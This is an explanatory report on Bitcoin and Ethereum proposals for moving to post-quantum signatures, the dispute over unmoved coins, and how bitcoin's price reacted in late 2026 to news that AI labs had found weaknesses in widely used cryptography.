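This protects coins against what the proposal calls "long exposure" attacks, in which a thief can work for as long as the public key is visible. Beast and colleagues wrote the proposal mainly with quantum computers in mind, but they also list future mathematical attacks on elliptic curves. P2MR does not stop a "short exposure" attack on a payment waiting for a block, because Alice's first script reveals her public key when she spends.

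Several older formats also hide the public key, so P2MR offers a careful owner little extra protection today. But it supports tapscript, the script language that came with Taproot. Tapscript has reserved instructions that developers could later turn into checks for post-quantum signatures. The older hashed formats can't be upgraded this way. Once Bitcoin supported a post-quantum signature, Alice could use her second script without moving her coins again.

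A typical P2MR payment needs 69 more bytes of signature data than the smallest Taproot payment, which is little compared with the signatures in the table. If an address has only one script, however, the current draft lets anyone spend its coins without running the script. Beast and colleagues did this to discourage such addresses and to keep the format free for later use, but a wallet with a bug could create one and lose its users' money.

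The proposal was still a draft in its July version, 0.12.0. *BIP 360 (Pay-to-Merkle-Root)*, a page on the site Learn Bitcoin, adds that Bitcoin has neither activated nor scheduled it. Its design has changed considerably since December 2024, and it got its present name only in February 2026. In July a developer reported building it into a private test version of Bitcoin Core, the software that most of the network runs. The developer's post, *BIP 360 (P2MR) implemented in Bitcoin Core on regtest*, describes mistakes in the proposal's test data and documentation. Such mistakes are normal at this stage, but they suggest that the work is still some way from release.

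### BIP-361: a deadline for the old signatures

BIP 360 is voluntary, so owners could leave their exposed coins where they are. *BIP 361* (Lopp, Papathanasiou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a two-phase plan to force owners to move them.

Phase A would begin 160,000 blocks, or about three years, after activation. From then on, the network would refuse payments to old-style addresses. Owners could still send coins out of them, but only to addresses that use post-quantum signatures. Two years later, Phase B would require anyone spending coins left in old-style addresses to provide an ordinary signature and also pass a test that a thief with the private key should fail.

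The test depends on something the owner knows and the thief doesn't. Since 2012 most new wallets have computed all their private keys from one starting secret, called a seed. At certain steps, which the BIP 32 standard calls "hardened", the wallet uses a hash function to compute the next private key from its parent. A thief who has worked out one private key from its public key can't reverse the hash to find the parent. The owner has the parent and could prove it with a zero-knowledge proof, which would convince the network without revealing the parent key. Alternatively, the owner could publish a hash of the secret and the intended payment, wait until it is on the ledger, and then reveal both. A thief who copied the secret at that point would be too late, because they would have no earlier hash to match it.

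Both methods rely on hash functions, so they should also work after a mathematical break that affected only elliptic curves. However, nobody knows how many coins such a test could rescue. Lopp and colleagues don't believe it can rescue coins in the old P2PK format, because the early wallets that used it made each private key separately instead of deriving it from a parent key.

This plan is milder than earlier versions. According to the draft in the review thread *BIP draft* (2025), owners who failed to upgrade would certainly lose access. CryptoSlate's *Bitcoin's quantum migration plan forces the network to choose* described the April 2026 version as a three-phase plan to end the old signatures entirely. Under the current version, last updated in June, most late movers would face only "additional friction".

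BIP-361 is also a draft, and it can't start without a separate proposal for a post-quantum signature, which the text lists as "TBD". BIP-360 provides a place for that signature but not the signature itself. If Bitcoin had activated BIP-361 on 5 December 2026, Phase B would have begun around the end of 2031. In the Bankless interview, Drake put the chance of Q-day in 2032 at 1% or more, so the timetable is tight even for a quantum attack. It would not help against a mathematical break that arrived within months.

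### Coins that nobody moves

Some owners will never meet a deadline because they have died or lost their keys. Drake guessed that their coins make up 10–12% of all bitcoins. His round figure was 2 million coins, about half of them Satoshi Nakamoto's, worth about $103 billion at the 4 December price. If the network's rules stay the same, whoever first gets a working attack can take most of them. The alternative is to freeze them by changing the rules so that nobody can spend them.

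Lopp and colleagues favour freezing coins that no test can rescue, or at least limiting how quickly anyone can take them. They cite Nakamoto's remark that lost coins make everyone else's worth slightly more, like "a donation to everyone". By the same logic, they argue, coins that a thief recovers make everyone else's worth less and are "a theft from everyone". They add that the thief may not want money. A hostile government could dump the coins to destroy confidence in Bitcoin, and nobody would know its motive in advance.

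The case for leaving the coins alone rests on property rights. Bitcoin's main promise is that nobody can take or block an owner's coins, and Drake thought this the stronger argument over the long run. Nobody can tell from the ledger whether an owner has died or is just holding the coins. Drake suggested that users might settle on an obvious cut-off, such as one of the "halvings", when the reward for mining a block drops by half, about every four years. Any coin that had not moved since the second halving, in July 2016, might count as lost. But that rule would have frozen the coins from 2009 and 2010 that owners apparently moved in early December.

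BIP-361 is fairer in this respect because the outcome depends on what owners do after being given five years' public notice. An owner in prison or a family that hasn't yet found a grandfather's backup could still miss the deadline, although the rescue test would help if the wallet was newer.

For P2PK coins, the paper supports a compromise called the "Hourglass" rule, which would limit how fast anyone can spend coins in that format, so that the market would absorb stolen coins gradually. But it also warns that slow theft leads to bidding wars, with rival thieves raising the fees they offer miners until much of the money goes to the miners. The rule might be preferable to a sudden sale of a million coins, but it would still reward thieves, and the genuine owners would have to compete with them.

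If the ledger split over the question, Drake expected large holders to decide the outcome by selling the version they liked less. His example was Strategy, a company that holds a few per cent of all bitcoins. He said its chairman, Michael Saylor, favours burning the coins. This is a realistic account of how the market might choose.

### Who decides, and who pays

Editors give a BIP a number and add it to a public collection, which Bitcoin Magazine's *bitcoin advances toward quantum resistance* notes is neither an endorsement nor a sign of future activation. Developers then write and review the code for Bitcoin Core. No committee can adopt the BIP, so miners have to choose to run the code, as do enough of the exchanges and ordinary users whose computers check the blocks.

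Developers prefer a "soft fork", a change that only makes the rules stricter, because computers running the old software still accept the new blocks. Both BIPs are designed as soft forks. Soft forks can still take a long time, as Taproot and SegWit did even though neither threatened to freeze anyone's coins. Developers first proposed Taproot in January 2018, and it took effect in November 2021 although hardly anyone opposed it. SegWit, the upgrade that introduced the signature discount, took less than two years but came amid the dispute that split off Bitcoin Cash.

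After activation, wallet makers have to support the new format and owners have to move their coins. The larger signatures would also slow this down, because millions of owners would compete for space in blocks that held fewer payments. RBC, a Russian news outlet summarising a *Financial Times* report from December, says that agreeing on the new protection could take years. It also reports a warning from BIP-361 co-author Christian Papathanasiou that Bitcoin would effectively die without an upgrade. IBTimes UK's *Bitcoin Hits Two-Year Low* (2026) also describes coordination as difficult, because no single company or regulator can impose a change.

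EconoTimes' *Adam Back Questions NSA Push for Quantum-Resistant Standards* (2026) reports that Back, who runs the Bitcoin company Blockstream, saw a case for replacing encryption quickly but less urgency about signatures. That is sensible for most of the internet, because a spy can record encrypted messages now and read them after a break, whereas no one can forge a signature until the break happens. Bitcoin is in a worse position than most users of signatures. More than 7 million coins already have visible public keys, and replacing the signatures could take years, so waiting for a clear danger would leave too little time.

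The industry has begun to spend money on the problem. On 23 July 2026 nine firms announced a group to support research on Bitcoin's long-term security, including post-quantum cryptography. They pledged $15 million over three years, according to Bitcoin Security Consortium's *Leading Financial Institutions and Bitcoin Companies Pledge $15 Million to Bitcoin Security* (2026). The members include Strategy, the most prominent bitcoin holder among them, as well as BlackRock, Coinbase, Fidelity Digital Assets and Back's Blockstream. Five million dollars a year could pay for a few dozen good researchers, but it is very little compared with what is at stake. The coins with visible keys are worth more than twenty thousand times the whole pledge.

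Money may not be the main obstacle. The Block's *Strategy, BlackRock form Bitcoin Security Consortium to prepare for quantum computing threat* reports that the group won't develop or govern the protocol or take positions on changes to it. This restraint is probably wise, because many Bitcoin users would resent BlackRock telling them which coins to freeze. But it also keeps the group from helping to settle the argument over unmoved coins, even though it can pay for better signatures. The promise covers only the group itself, so its members could still sell the coins on one side of a split.

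### Ethereum's hash-only plan

Ethereum's developers change its rules every year or so through scheduled upgrades that they plan together in public calls, so a large replacement is easier to organise than on Bitcoin. In the Bankless interview, Drake gave 2029 as his date to make Ethereum fully post-quantum, three years before the Q-day he was preparing for. He called the work an opportunity for Ethereum to become the first global financial system that quantum computers can't break.

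The plan Drake now promotes, called PQAI, would remove elliptic curves without putting lattices in their place. EconoTimes reports that it would replace three parts of the system:

- Wallets would stop using ECDSA and sign with a scheme based on Keccak, the hash function Ethereum already uses.
- Validators would stop using BLS, a type of elliptic-curve signature that anyone can add together, so that thousands of votes take up no more room than one. Hash-based signatures have no structure that would allow this. A computer would instead check all the votes and produce a SNARK, a short proof that it had checked them correctly. These proofs would use only hash functions and would run on leanVM, a system built for making them.
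- Data availability sampling would use hashes in place of KZG commitments, its present elliptic-curve method.

The short proofs could also solve the size problem. If one proof can stand for a thousand wallet signatures, the network doesn't have to keep all thousand on the ledger. But the proofs add complexity, because somebody has to compute them quickly and a mistake in the proof system could let through a forged payment. Drake wants end-to-end formal verification of each part, meaning a computer-checked proof that the code does what its designers intended.

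EconoTimes reports that Ethereum's developers aim to include the work in an upgrade known for now as I*, but might move it up to the preceding upgrade, Hegota. After the upgrade, owners would still have to switch their accounts to the new signatures. Some never will, so the Ethereum community will also have to debate what to do with abandoned accounts.

Drake thinks networks could have some time to act after a break, because a company that found one could prove it existed while withholding the method. He estimated that openly available AI models are about nine months behind unreleased ones, so networks might have that long before other people could find the method themselves. Rival AI companies, which the estimate leaves out, could find it sooner. Nine months might be enough for Ethereum if the new code were already finished, but it would not be enough for Bitcoin at anything like its usual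 pace.

### An emergency switch

Qureshi's proposal, "Cryptographic Recovery Mode", is meant for a break that comes before a network has finished replacing its signatures. It would work roughly like this:

1. While ordinary signatures are still safe, each user creates a hash-based backup key and registers it on the blockchain.
2. Everyone goes on making payments with ordinary signatures, so the bulky ones take up no space in daily use.
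3. If ordinary signatures fail, the validators enforce recovery. The network then accepts a registered user's backup key as proof of ownership instead of the old signature.

This is much easier than replacing every signature at once, and it suits a mathematical break, which might come suddenly or not at all. But it works only for people who prepare. Someone who tried to register after the break would have to prove ownership with an ordinary signature, which a thief could also produce. Users would also have to keep a second secret for years. On a network where registration needs an ordinary signature, registering an address that had never been used would reveal its public key, which bunker mode tries to prevent. A format like P2MR could avoid this on Bitcoin by including the backup in a new address from the start.

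The network would have to agree in advance on who can trigger recovery and on what evidence. A message signed with a key kept offline might come from a thief or from an owner playing a joke. Acting too late would let thieves empty accounts, while a false alarm would lock out everyone without a backup. Ethereum's validators would need their own hash-based keys in case the break also affected the signatures on their votes. Bitcoin's miners could enforce recovery only if users had already adopted a soft fork that allowed it.

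A strict version of the switch would also freeze the coins of everyone who had never registered a backup key. That would include Nakamoto's early coins unless Nakamoto came back to register one, so a network would have to settle the dispute over unmoved coins before adopting the switch.

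## How prices moved in October and November

Bitcoin fell by about 3% around the time of OpenAI's release, an ordinary one-day move. A week after Drake's warning, the price was still within 3% of its level just before he posted. By late November it had fallen about 27%, but most of that loss came in mid-November, more than a month after the release.

Bitcoin trades day and night, so it has no single closing price. The table combines morning prices, end-of-day prices and prices from market reports. A difference of 1% or 2% between neighbouring rows may only reflect the times of day at which the prices were recorded.

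| Date in 2026 | Bitcoin price | Compared with the morning of 7 October | Time of day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 October | $84,733 | +1.2% | Morning |
| 6 October | $86,281 | +3.0% | Morning |
| 7 October | $83,759 | – | Morning, before Drake's post |
| 9 October | $82,900 | −1.0% | Early trading |
| 14 October | $83,390 | −0.4% | Morning |
| 23 October | $81,546 | −2.6% | Morning |
| 30 October | $77,160 | −7.9% | End of day |
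| 1 November | $78,235 | −6.6% | End of day |
| 4 November | $78,520 | −6.3% | Morning |
| 12 November | Just under $72,000 | −14% | Brief dip |
| 16 November | $62,006 | −26% | Low point of a sell-off |
| 22 November | $61,271 | −27% | End of the week |
| 26 November | About $60,900 | −27% | News ticker |

### The first week

*Current price of Bitcoin for October 7, 2026* (Hostetler, 2026) gives a price of $83,759 at 7:15 a.m. New York time, 2.9% lower than a day earlier. OpenAI published its results on 6 October, so they could have contributed to that fall. Drake posted his warning at 10:15 a.m. that day, according to the timestamp in the post's ID number on X, so it came too late to contribute.

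Traders had another reason to sell that morning. Baystreet.ca's *Crypto Pulls Back As U.S. Treasury Yields Continue Rising* attributed the drop to interest rates on US government bonds, which had reached their highest level in nearly 25 years. Bitcoin pays no interest, so it becomes less attractive when safe bonds pay more. Two days later, Baystreet.ca's *Bitcoin Heads For Losing Week As Bond Yields Rise* gave the same reason for a 4% weekly loss. ActionForex's *Bitcoin, Ether Correction Deepens as Macro Shock Exposes a Tired Rally* (2026) described a rally that was already weakening. Investors were taking money out of bitcoin funds, and forced sales of coins bought with borrowed money pushed the price down further.

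Bitcoin fell 1% between the morning of Drake's post and early trading on 9 October. It dropped to $81,222 in the early hours of 13 October but soon recovered to $83,387, according to Morningstar's *Bitcoin Edges Higher After Dollar, Yields Ease* (2026), a Dow Jones report. Analysts at the exchange Bitfinex expected the US inflation figures due the following day to be the next big test for the price. Morningstar's *Bitcoin Hovers Below $84,000 Ahead of Key Inflation Data* (2026) reports that Bitcoin was at $83,390 as traders waited for the figures. News tickers on 14 October also showed prices around $81,600, 2.6% below the level just before Drake's post.

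Moves of this size are normal for Bitcoin. *BTC/USD* (2026), a table of daily prices on Bitfinex, shows that Bitcoin moved by more than 2.9% on three of the fourteen days up to 21 August, rising each time, by as much as 7.1%. It moved by less than 1% on nine of the other days. The standard deviation of the fourteen daily changes is 2.7%.

Fourteen days is a short period, and this one included a sudden rally, but monthly figures for the year so far give a similar result. returnsview's *Bitcoin (BTC) monthly returns heatmap, 2010–2026* (2026) lists returns for the nine months from January to September 2026, ranging from a 20.4% loss in June to a 24.9% gain in August. Their standard deviation is about 14%, which corresponds to about 2.6% a day if each day's move is independent of the last. The fall before Drake's post was therefore only slightly larger than one standard deviation.

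Bitcoin also had bigger one-day falls the previous autumn. It lost 5.57% on 4 November 2025 and 3.39% on 13 November, according to Dow Jones Newswires' *CoinDesk Bitcoin Price Index Lost 3.39% to $98076.07* (2025).

Roberts was therefore right when he wrote in *Fortune* on 12 October that the news had caused "barely a ripple in the market". He also took the calm as a signal that crypto and financial leaders had at least some time to decide what to do, which is harder to defend because traders can react only to what they know. Anthropic found its weakness in elliptic curves that same month, but the public didn't hear about it until December. Few investors were frightened enough to sell, but that was poor evidence of how long the underlying mathematics would remain secure.

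### Separating one piece of news from the rest

Economists use a method called an event study to estimate how much of a price change came from one piece of news. They take a period before the news and measure how the asset usually moves when the wider market moves. This lets them estimate the return they would have expected without the news. They then subtract it from what actually happened:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

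Whether Bitcoin did better or worse than expected can depend on what counts as the wider market. CoinLab's *Crypto market weekly review* (2026) for 16–22 November reports a 6.2% fall in Bitcoin and a 10% fall in the Nasdaq, an American share index with many technology companies. If both falls cover the same week and Bitcoin usually moves one for one with the Nasdaq, the expected return was −10% and the abnormal return was +3.8%, so Bitcoin did better than expected. If Bitcoin and the Nasdaq are unrelated, the expected return was roughly zero and the abnormal return was about −6.2%.

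Neither assumption is clearly right for autumn 2026. According to the Dow Jones report of 13 October, Bitcoin had been strongly correlated with technology shares during the year but was increasingly moving separately from them. AI companies' shares were falling around the world that day, while cryptocurrencies held up better. An expected return for October based on the relationship measured over the summer might therefore be wrong.

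Comparing Bitcoin with other cryptocurrencies has a different problem, because most of the large ones also rely on elliptic curves. If the warning had frightened investors equally about all of them, Bitcoin would have fallen as much as the benchmark, and its abnormal return would have been zero. Bitcoin also makes up about 60% of the crypto market's value, so a benchmark covering the whole market would be mostly Bitcoin. Coins that already use hash-based signatures would be a better comparison in principle, but few people trade them, and their prices swing for unrelated reasons.

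Even with a perfect benchmark, a small effect would be hard to distinguish from Bitcoin's ordinary price swings. Researchers usually want an abnormal return of about twice the standard deviation before they treat it as more than chance, which for Bitcoin means a one-day move of about 5%. The 2.9% fall before Drake's post would be too small to meet that threshold even if rising bond yields had played no part in it.

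A longer window can capture slow reactions, but it also includes more unrelated price movement. If daily moves are independent, the standard deviation of the total move grows with the square root of the number of days. Over a week it is about 2.6% × √7, or 6.9%, so only a move of about 14%, or two standard deviations, would stand out.

Researchers can address this by averaging over many similar events. With 25 comparable announcements, the standard deviation of the average would be a fifth as large, or about 0.5%, and a 1% effect would become detectable. This could work for quantum computing announcements, which companies make regularly. It is much less useful for a release on the scale of OpenAI's, which had no close precedent.

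The method also needs a clear date on which investors learned the news. Drake's post can be dated to the minute, but Anthropic's lattice results are harder to date because Charles Hoskinson's hash gave away the paper's title before Anthropic published it. A study that looked only at prices from 30 November onwards could miss a reaction to the leak.

### What a fall of 2.5% could mean

News tickers on 7 October also showed Bitcoin down about 2.5% over a day. A simple calculation can estimate how much investors' beliefs would have to change to produce a fall of that size.

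Suppose a coin is worth $100 if its cryptography holds and nothing if somebody breaks it. Investors who see no chance of a break will pay $100. If they come to see a 2.5% chance, they will pay $97.50. If nothing else has changed, a 2.5% fall in the price therefore matches a rise of 2.5 percentage points in the perceived probability of a break.

If investors had already put the chance at 10%, the coin would have been worth $90, and a 2.5% fall would have taken it to $87.75. That price implies a 12.25% chance, a rise of only 2.25 points.

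The estimate depends more on how far investors expected a break to cut the price. Coins might keep some value after a break, because the network could replace its signatures and some buyers might come back. If investors expected the price to drop by 80%, a 2.5% fall would correspond to a rise of about 3.1 percentage points in the probability of a break. If they expected it to halve, the rise would be 5 points.

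None of these figures measures what investors thought in October. The calculation assumes that nothing else affected the price, but bond yields had just reached their highest level in almost 25 years. Some holders may also have believed the warning and kept their coins because they thought they could sell before anyone else did.

Ordinary variation in the price makes the effect of the news even harder to measure. Allowing two standard deviations either side of the 2.9% fall in Hostetler's figures, the news could have lowered the price by as much as 8% or raised it by about 2%. In the simple model, that range covers everything from no new fear to an 8-point rise in the perceived probability of a break. Haseeb Qureshi left a 5% chance that something would go wrong. If every investor had moved from complete confidence to his figure overnight, and had expected a break to make coins worthless,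 nobody could have reliably detected the change in one day's prices.

### From mid-October to the Binance theft

Bitcoin's price began to fall in the second half of October. *Current price of Bitcoin for October 23, 2026* (Hostetler, 2026) gives $81,546, and by 26 October the price was below $80,000. CoinMarketCap's *Bitcoin Price Holds 4% Above Galaxy's Bear-Market Tripwire* reports that the research arm of the crypto company Galaxy believed Bitcoin's long decline had ended in June. Galaxy had said it would abandon that view if the price fell to $76,540.

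Later that week, thieves took about $6.3 billion in assets from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. They got in through the company's own systems, without breaking ECDSA. The National's *Bitcoin slides below $77,000 after Binance hit by biggest crypto theft* (2026) describes the attack as the biggest crypto theft on record and links it to North Korean hackers.

Basis Desk's *Crypto Market Close Oct. 30, 2026* (2026) shows that Bitcoin finished that day at $77,160, roughly 3% below its level on 26 October, after dipping to $76,240. Across all bitcoins, that drop amounts to nearly $50 billion, almost eight times what the thieves took. But a 3% change over four days is well within Bitcoin's usual range, and 31 of the 50 largest cryptocurrencies rose on 30 October. An event study might therefore not have detected even a record theft.

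Coin flows suggest that some large holders were more worried about exchanges than about Bitcoin. Owners usually send coins to an exchange to sell them and withdraw coins to hold them themselves. On 30 October, large deposits to exchanges totalled $5.2 billion and large withdrawals $4.1 billion. By 1 November, large deposits had fallen to $1.9 billion and large withdrawals had risen to $4.4 billion, according to Basis Desk's *Crypto Market Close Nov. 1, 2026* (2026).

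The theft weighed on the market for several more days. A Thai-language report of 3 November by the financial news site RYT9 puts Bitcoin at about $76,800, near its lowest point for a month. It also mentions a reported hack of BTCPay, a tool that shops use to accept bitcoin. Investors were also holding back before the US midterm elections, because crypto rules might change if Republicans lost their majority in Congress.

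Bitcoin lost 7.3% in October, its worst October since 2014, according to Infox.ru's *Биткоин показал худший результат в октябре впервые с 2014 года* (2026), which uses figures from the data firm Coinglass. Bitcoin usually rises in October, so the record makes the fall sound more dramatic than it was. January, February and June 2026 were all worse. Returnsview reports that Bitcoin was already down 4.2% for the month by 26 October, so more than half of the loss came before the theft.

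### The November sell-off

Bitcoin had recovered to $78,520 by the morning of 4 November (Hostetler, 2026, *Current price of Bitcoin for November 4, 2026*), which was within 2% of its level before the theft. Its steepest fall came in the week to 17 November, when it lost about 12%. *Bitcoin’s November Loss Reaches 16.08%* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives that figure for the month up to that date, up from the 4.16% EconoTimes had reported a week earlier.

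On 12 November bitcoin briefly fell below $72,000. Ishtiaque (2026), in *Crypto News Today*, blamed forced sales, continuing withdrawals from bitcoin funds and renewed worries about inflation. Four days later it fell to $62,006, and Ishtiaque (2026), in *Bitcoin Price Today*, again pointed to fund withdrawals and the economy, along with investors' declining willingness to take risks. It fell as low as $55,130 over the following days, about a third below its level on the morning of Drake's post, before recovering to $61,271 on 22 November. CoinLab's review of that week reports $1.24 billion withdrawn from bitcoin funds and $2.4 billion of forced sales in a single day.

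Hindustan Times' *Bitcoin falls 49% from record high* (2026) blamed the Binance hack, $2.6 billion of fund withdrawals and weak demand. The 49% fall is from a peak of about $126,000 in October 2025, and Bitcoin was already 32% below that peak on the morning of 6 October 2026. Most of the fall therefore had nothing to do with the hack or OpenAI's mathematics.

The theft is also a weak explanation for the timing, since Bitcoin had nearly recovered from it before the worst of the selling began. It may still have made people more willing to sell when other bad news arrived. The economic explanation fits better, because technology shares were falling too. The sell-off also returned Bitcoin to roughly the $63,000 to $65,000 range where it had traded in the first half of August, before that month's rally.

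These market reports don't list OpenAI's results as a cause in their headlines or summaries. The results may still have had an influence, because "fund withdrawals" and "forced sales" describe how people sold without explaining why. Investors don't have to give a reason for selling shares in a bitcoin fund, and some may have been thinking about AI and cryptography.

Ether fell 33%, from $2,579 on the morning of 7 October to about $1,730 in late November, while Bitcoin fell about 26%. Investors worried about exposed public keys might well have sold Ether first, because almost every Ethereum account in regular use has one. But smaller cryptocurrencies usually fall further than Bitcoin in a general sell-off, so Ether's larger fall doesn't settle the question either.

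The timing of the price moves is the best evidence that OpenAI's release did not have a large effect. Drake's warning drew millions of views in October, when the price barely moved. It could have caused the November crash only if investors ignored it for about five weeks and then acted on it during a fall in technology shares.

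## Why Bitcoin fell sharply in December

Bitcoin fell 31% in two days, from about $59,000 early on 3 December to $40,953, its lowest price since January 2024. The fall began within a day of a warning in which three US agencies disclosed that AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use. By 7 December the price had recovered to about $47,600.

| Date in 2026 | Bitcoin price | What had happened by then |
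|---|---|---|
| 26 November | About $60,900 | Aaronson had written about undisclosed "bombshells" |
| 29 November, start of the day | About $59,000 | Rumours about RSA were beginning to spread |
| Early 3 December | About $59,000 | US agencies had published their warnings |
| 3 December, morning in New York | $52,838, after a low near $51,000 | Eight technology companies had backed the agencies |
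| 4 December, morning | Close to $50,000 | Selling had continued overnight |
| 5 December, early | $40,953 | Weekend trading had begun |
| 5 December, around midday in New York | $43,300 to $44,700 | Anthropic and OpenAI had published a joint statement |
| 6 December, early | $43,137 | The rise after the statement had faded |
| 7 December | $47,600 to $48,300 | Both companies had promised tighter safeguards |

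### Rumours about RSA

The rumours before the fall concerned RSA, which helps secure many websites but is not used for Bitcoin's signatures. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review* that traces the rumours to Aaronson's post in the last week of November. Within days, talk of "bombshells" had become a specific claim that an AI had found a fast way to factor large numbers.

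There was little public evidence for the rumour about RSA-2048. An Anthropic engineer had used Claude to help factor a 270-digit number, but Claude had coordinated the computers without finding a new method. RSA-2048 uses 617-digit numbers.

*Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how the story grew over the following weekend. Another Anthropic engineer, Steve Weis, shared a link to a statement that the CIRG panel of cryptographers had not yet published. Elon Musk then wrote that he had heard "from a few people" that an AI company might have broken RSA-2048. On Monday 30 November, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency said it was reviewing the claim (*German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked*, The Straits Times, 2026). The agency would have had to review such a serious claim even if it thought it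 was false, but the announcement made the rumour sound more official. No AI company confirmed it, and CIRG's statement turned out to be about Anthropic's lattice results.

Early on 3 December, Bitcoin's price was about the same as before the weekend. Rumours alone had hardly moved it, even though Musk had repeated them.

### Two official warnings on one day

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, published a joint statement with two other cybersecurity bodies. The version on NSA's site said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "the security of some cryptography currently in use". After consulting the companies, NSA and its partners judged that recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography", but they still wanted industry and government to upgrade quickly.

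The NSA also published a notice that day, which sounded more alarming. The agency warned that the new discoveries, together with the older danger from quantum computers, posed "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" (quoted in Tsai's 2026 blog post, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

The two notices are compatible. The NSA addressed the second to people who run classified and military networks, where a message that an enemy records today may still need to be secret in twenty years. A weakness can be serious for them without putting the public at immediate risk. But people with savings in bitcoin would also want to know about a threat that was narrow or a few years away, and the denial of an "immediate and widespread" threat didn't rule out either.

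In accompanying guidance, the NSA told operators to find and remove several older methods. Matishak and Martin note that these include some that cryptocurrencies use. They add that the NSA does not approve any of these methods for national security systems and that its guidance does not describe them as broken or weakened. A trader who saw only the list could easily have missed both points.

More warnings came that night. Apple, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, Cloudflare, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly urged organisations to adopt post-quantum encryption "as soon as possible". Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare, which carries and protects a large share of web traffic, went further on X, writing, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." He advised people to assume that the systems to worry about were "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography". His post's ID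 number dates it to 10:25 p.m. in New York.

Prince, the head of a large internet company, told people what to assume without giving details of what he had learned. But he did name the kind of mathematics that Bitcoin's signatures rely on. By the next morning in New York, Bitcoin had fallen almost 14%. The official notices, the companies' appeal and Prince's post came so close together that it is impossible to tell from prices which mattered most.

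### From $59,000 to $41,000

BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026), an AFP report, gives a price of $52,838 later that morning, down 10.6%. Unlike October's moves, the drop of almost 14% was far too large to be ordinary variation. It was more than five times the standard deviation of Bitcoin's daily changes earlier in the year, which was about 2.6%.

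British officials and cybersecurity experts tried to calm fears on 3 December. The officials confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery but saw "no immediate threat". In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reported that experts said there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, though they too wanted businesses to upgrade soon.

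The worst of the selling came afterwards. Bitcoin lost about 15% between early Thursday and Friday morning, and then another 18% by early Saturday. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026) reports that the price had by then fallen to about half its level of 4 November. The second drop is harder to link to a particular piece of news than the first. Forced sales had probably replaced the warnings as the main cause. Fewer people also trade at weekends, so each large sale moves the price further.

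### What Anthropic and OpenAI admitted

On Saturday 5 December the two companies gave their first joint account of the findings. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI each published the statement on their own sites. They said that:

- their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models in recent months;
- the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed;
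- the findings are not "an immediate threat to the public";
- NIST's post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses;
- the US government's announcement of 2 December referred to these findings, which have nothing to do with Anthropic's lattice papers.

A weakness in the mathematics behind a signature scheme is harder to fix quickly than a mistake in a wallet app. A programmer can correct the app without changing the scheme, but a weak scheme affects every program that uses it, even those written correctly.

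The companies did not name an algorithm or say how much easier an attack had become, what computers it would need or when it might become practical. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that this leaves open whether the findings affect elliptic curves. The companies neither confirmed nor denied the press reports of an elliptic-curve weakness.

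Bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to almost $44,700 after Saturday's statement appeared and lost the gain the same afternoon. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that US officials and the companies had coordinated their messages that day to calm people. But investors had already heard on Wednesday that there was no immediate threat, so the main news in the statement was that the flaws were real and that two companies had found them independently. The companies also said that "American labs are not the only research labs". They meant this as a reason to upgrade quickly, but it also suggested that others might find the same weaknesses.

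The price recovered over the rest of the weekend. AsiaOne's *Bitcoin steadies above near-3-year low, but worries over AI risks persist* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, puts the price at $48,300 on Monday. It attributes the recovery to crypto executives' efforts to play down the danger, the AI companies' promise to stop their models from helping with attacks, and a $10 million programme from Binance to prepare the industry. Some buyers may simply have thought the price was low after it fell 31% in two days.

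### Losses and forced sales

The analytics firm Glassnode estimates how much money holders lose when they sell bitcoin for less than they paid. It records a realised loss whenever a coin moves at a lower price than when it last moved. Someone who bought a bitcoin for $84,000 in early October and sold it for $50,000 in December would add $34,000 to the total.

Holders realised about $4 billion of losses on 3 December and $5 billion on 4 December, according to *Bitcoin Realized Losses Hit $5 Billion in a Single Day* (Belov, 2026). Each was a daily record at the time, and no other two days in Glassnode's data add up to $9 billion. During February's crash, losses took a week to reach $9.1 billion, and in the worst week of November they totalled $5.3 billion.

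Records in dollars partly reflect Bitcoin's growth. Friday's $5 billion was about half a percent of the value of all bitcoins, and Belov warns that the 2022 crash may have driven out a larger share of investors even though losses peaked at a lower dollar amount. The measure can also record losses on coins that weren't sold. An owner who moved a coin to a never-used address as a precaution that week, as Drake had advised in October, would have created a realised loss unless the analysts could tell that the same person owned both addresses. The miners' coins from 2009 and 2010 that moved on 3 December didn't add to the losses, because their owners had acquired them when they were worth almost nothing.

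Borrowing made the fall steeper. A trader might put up $5,900 and borrow $53,100 to buy one bitcoin at $59,000. If the price drops 10%, the coin is worth what the trader owes. The exchange sells the coin a little before that point to make sure the lender gets the money back, and the sale pushes the price towards the level at which the next trader's coin must be sold. Traders call this forced sale a liquidation. IBTimes UK's *Crypto Bloodbath Sees $203B Wiped Out in 24 Hours* (2026) reports mass liquidations as the whole crypto market lost more than $203 billion in a day.

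Investors in bitcoin funds also sold, but not much faster than before. BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin steadies above near-3-year low, but worries over AI risks persist* (2026), a later version of the Reuters report, reports withdrawals of nearly $900 million since Thursday and nearly $7 billion over the past month. That is about $450 million a day over the two trading days, compared with a little over $300 million a day earlier in the month. The funds' shares don't trade on American stock exchanges at weekends, so the drop to $40,953 must have come mostly from trading in bitcoin itself or bets on its price.

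### Why Bitcoin fell further than Ether

Tyler Winklevoss, who co-founded the crypto exchange Gemini, saw "no justification" for a 40% fall in a month unless investors doubted that Bitcoin could upgrade its cryptography within six to twelve months, according to ABC News' *Why is bitcoin plunging?* (2026). He expected the price to "rebound quickly" if developers could show that the upgrade would happen in that time.

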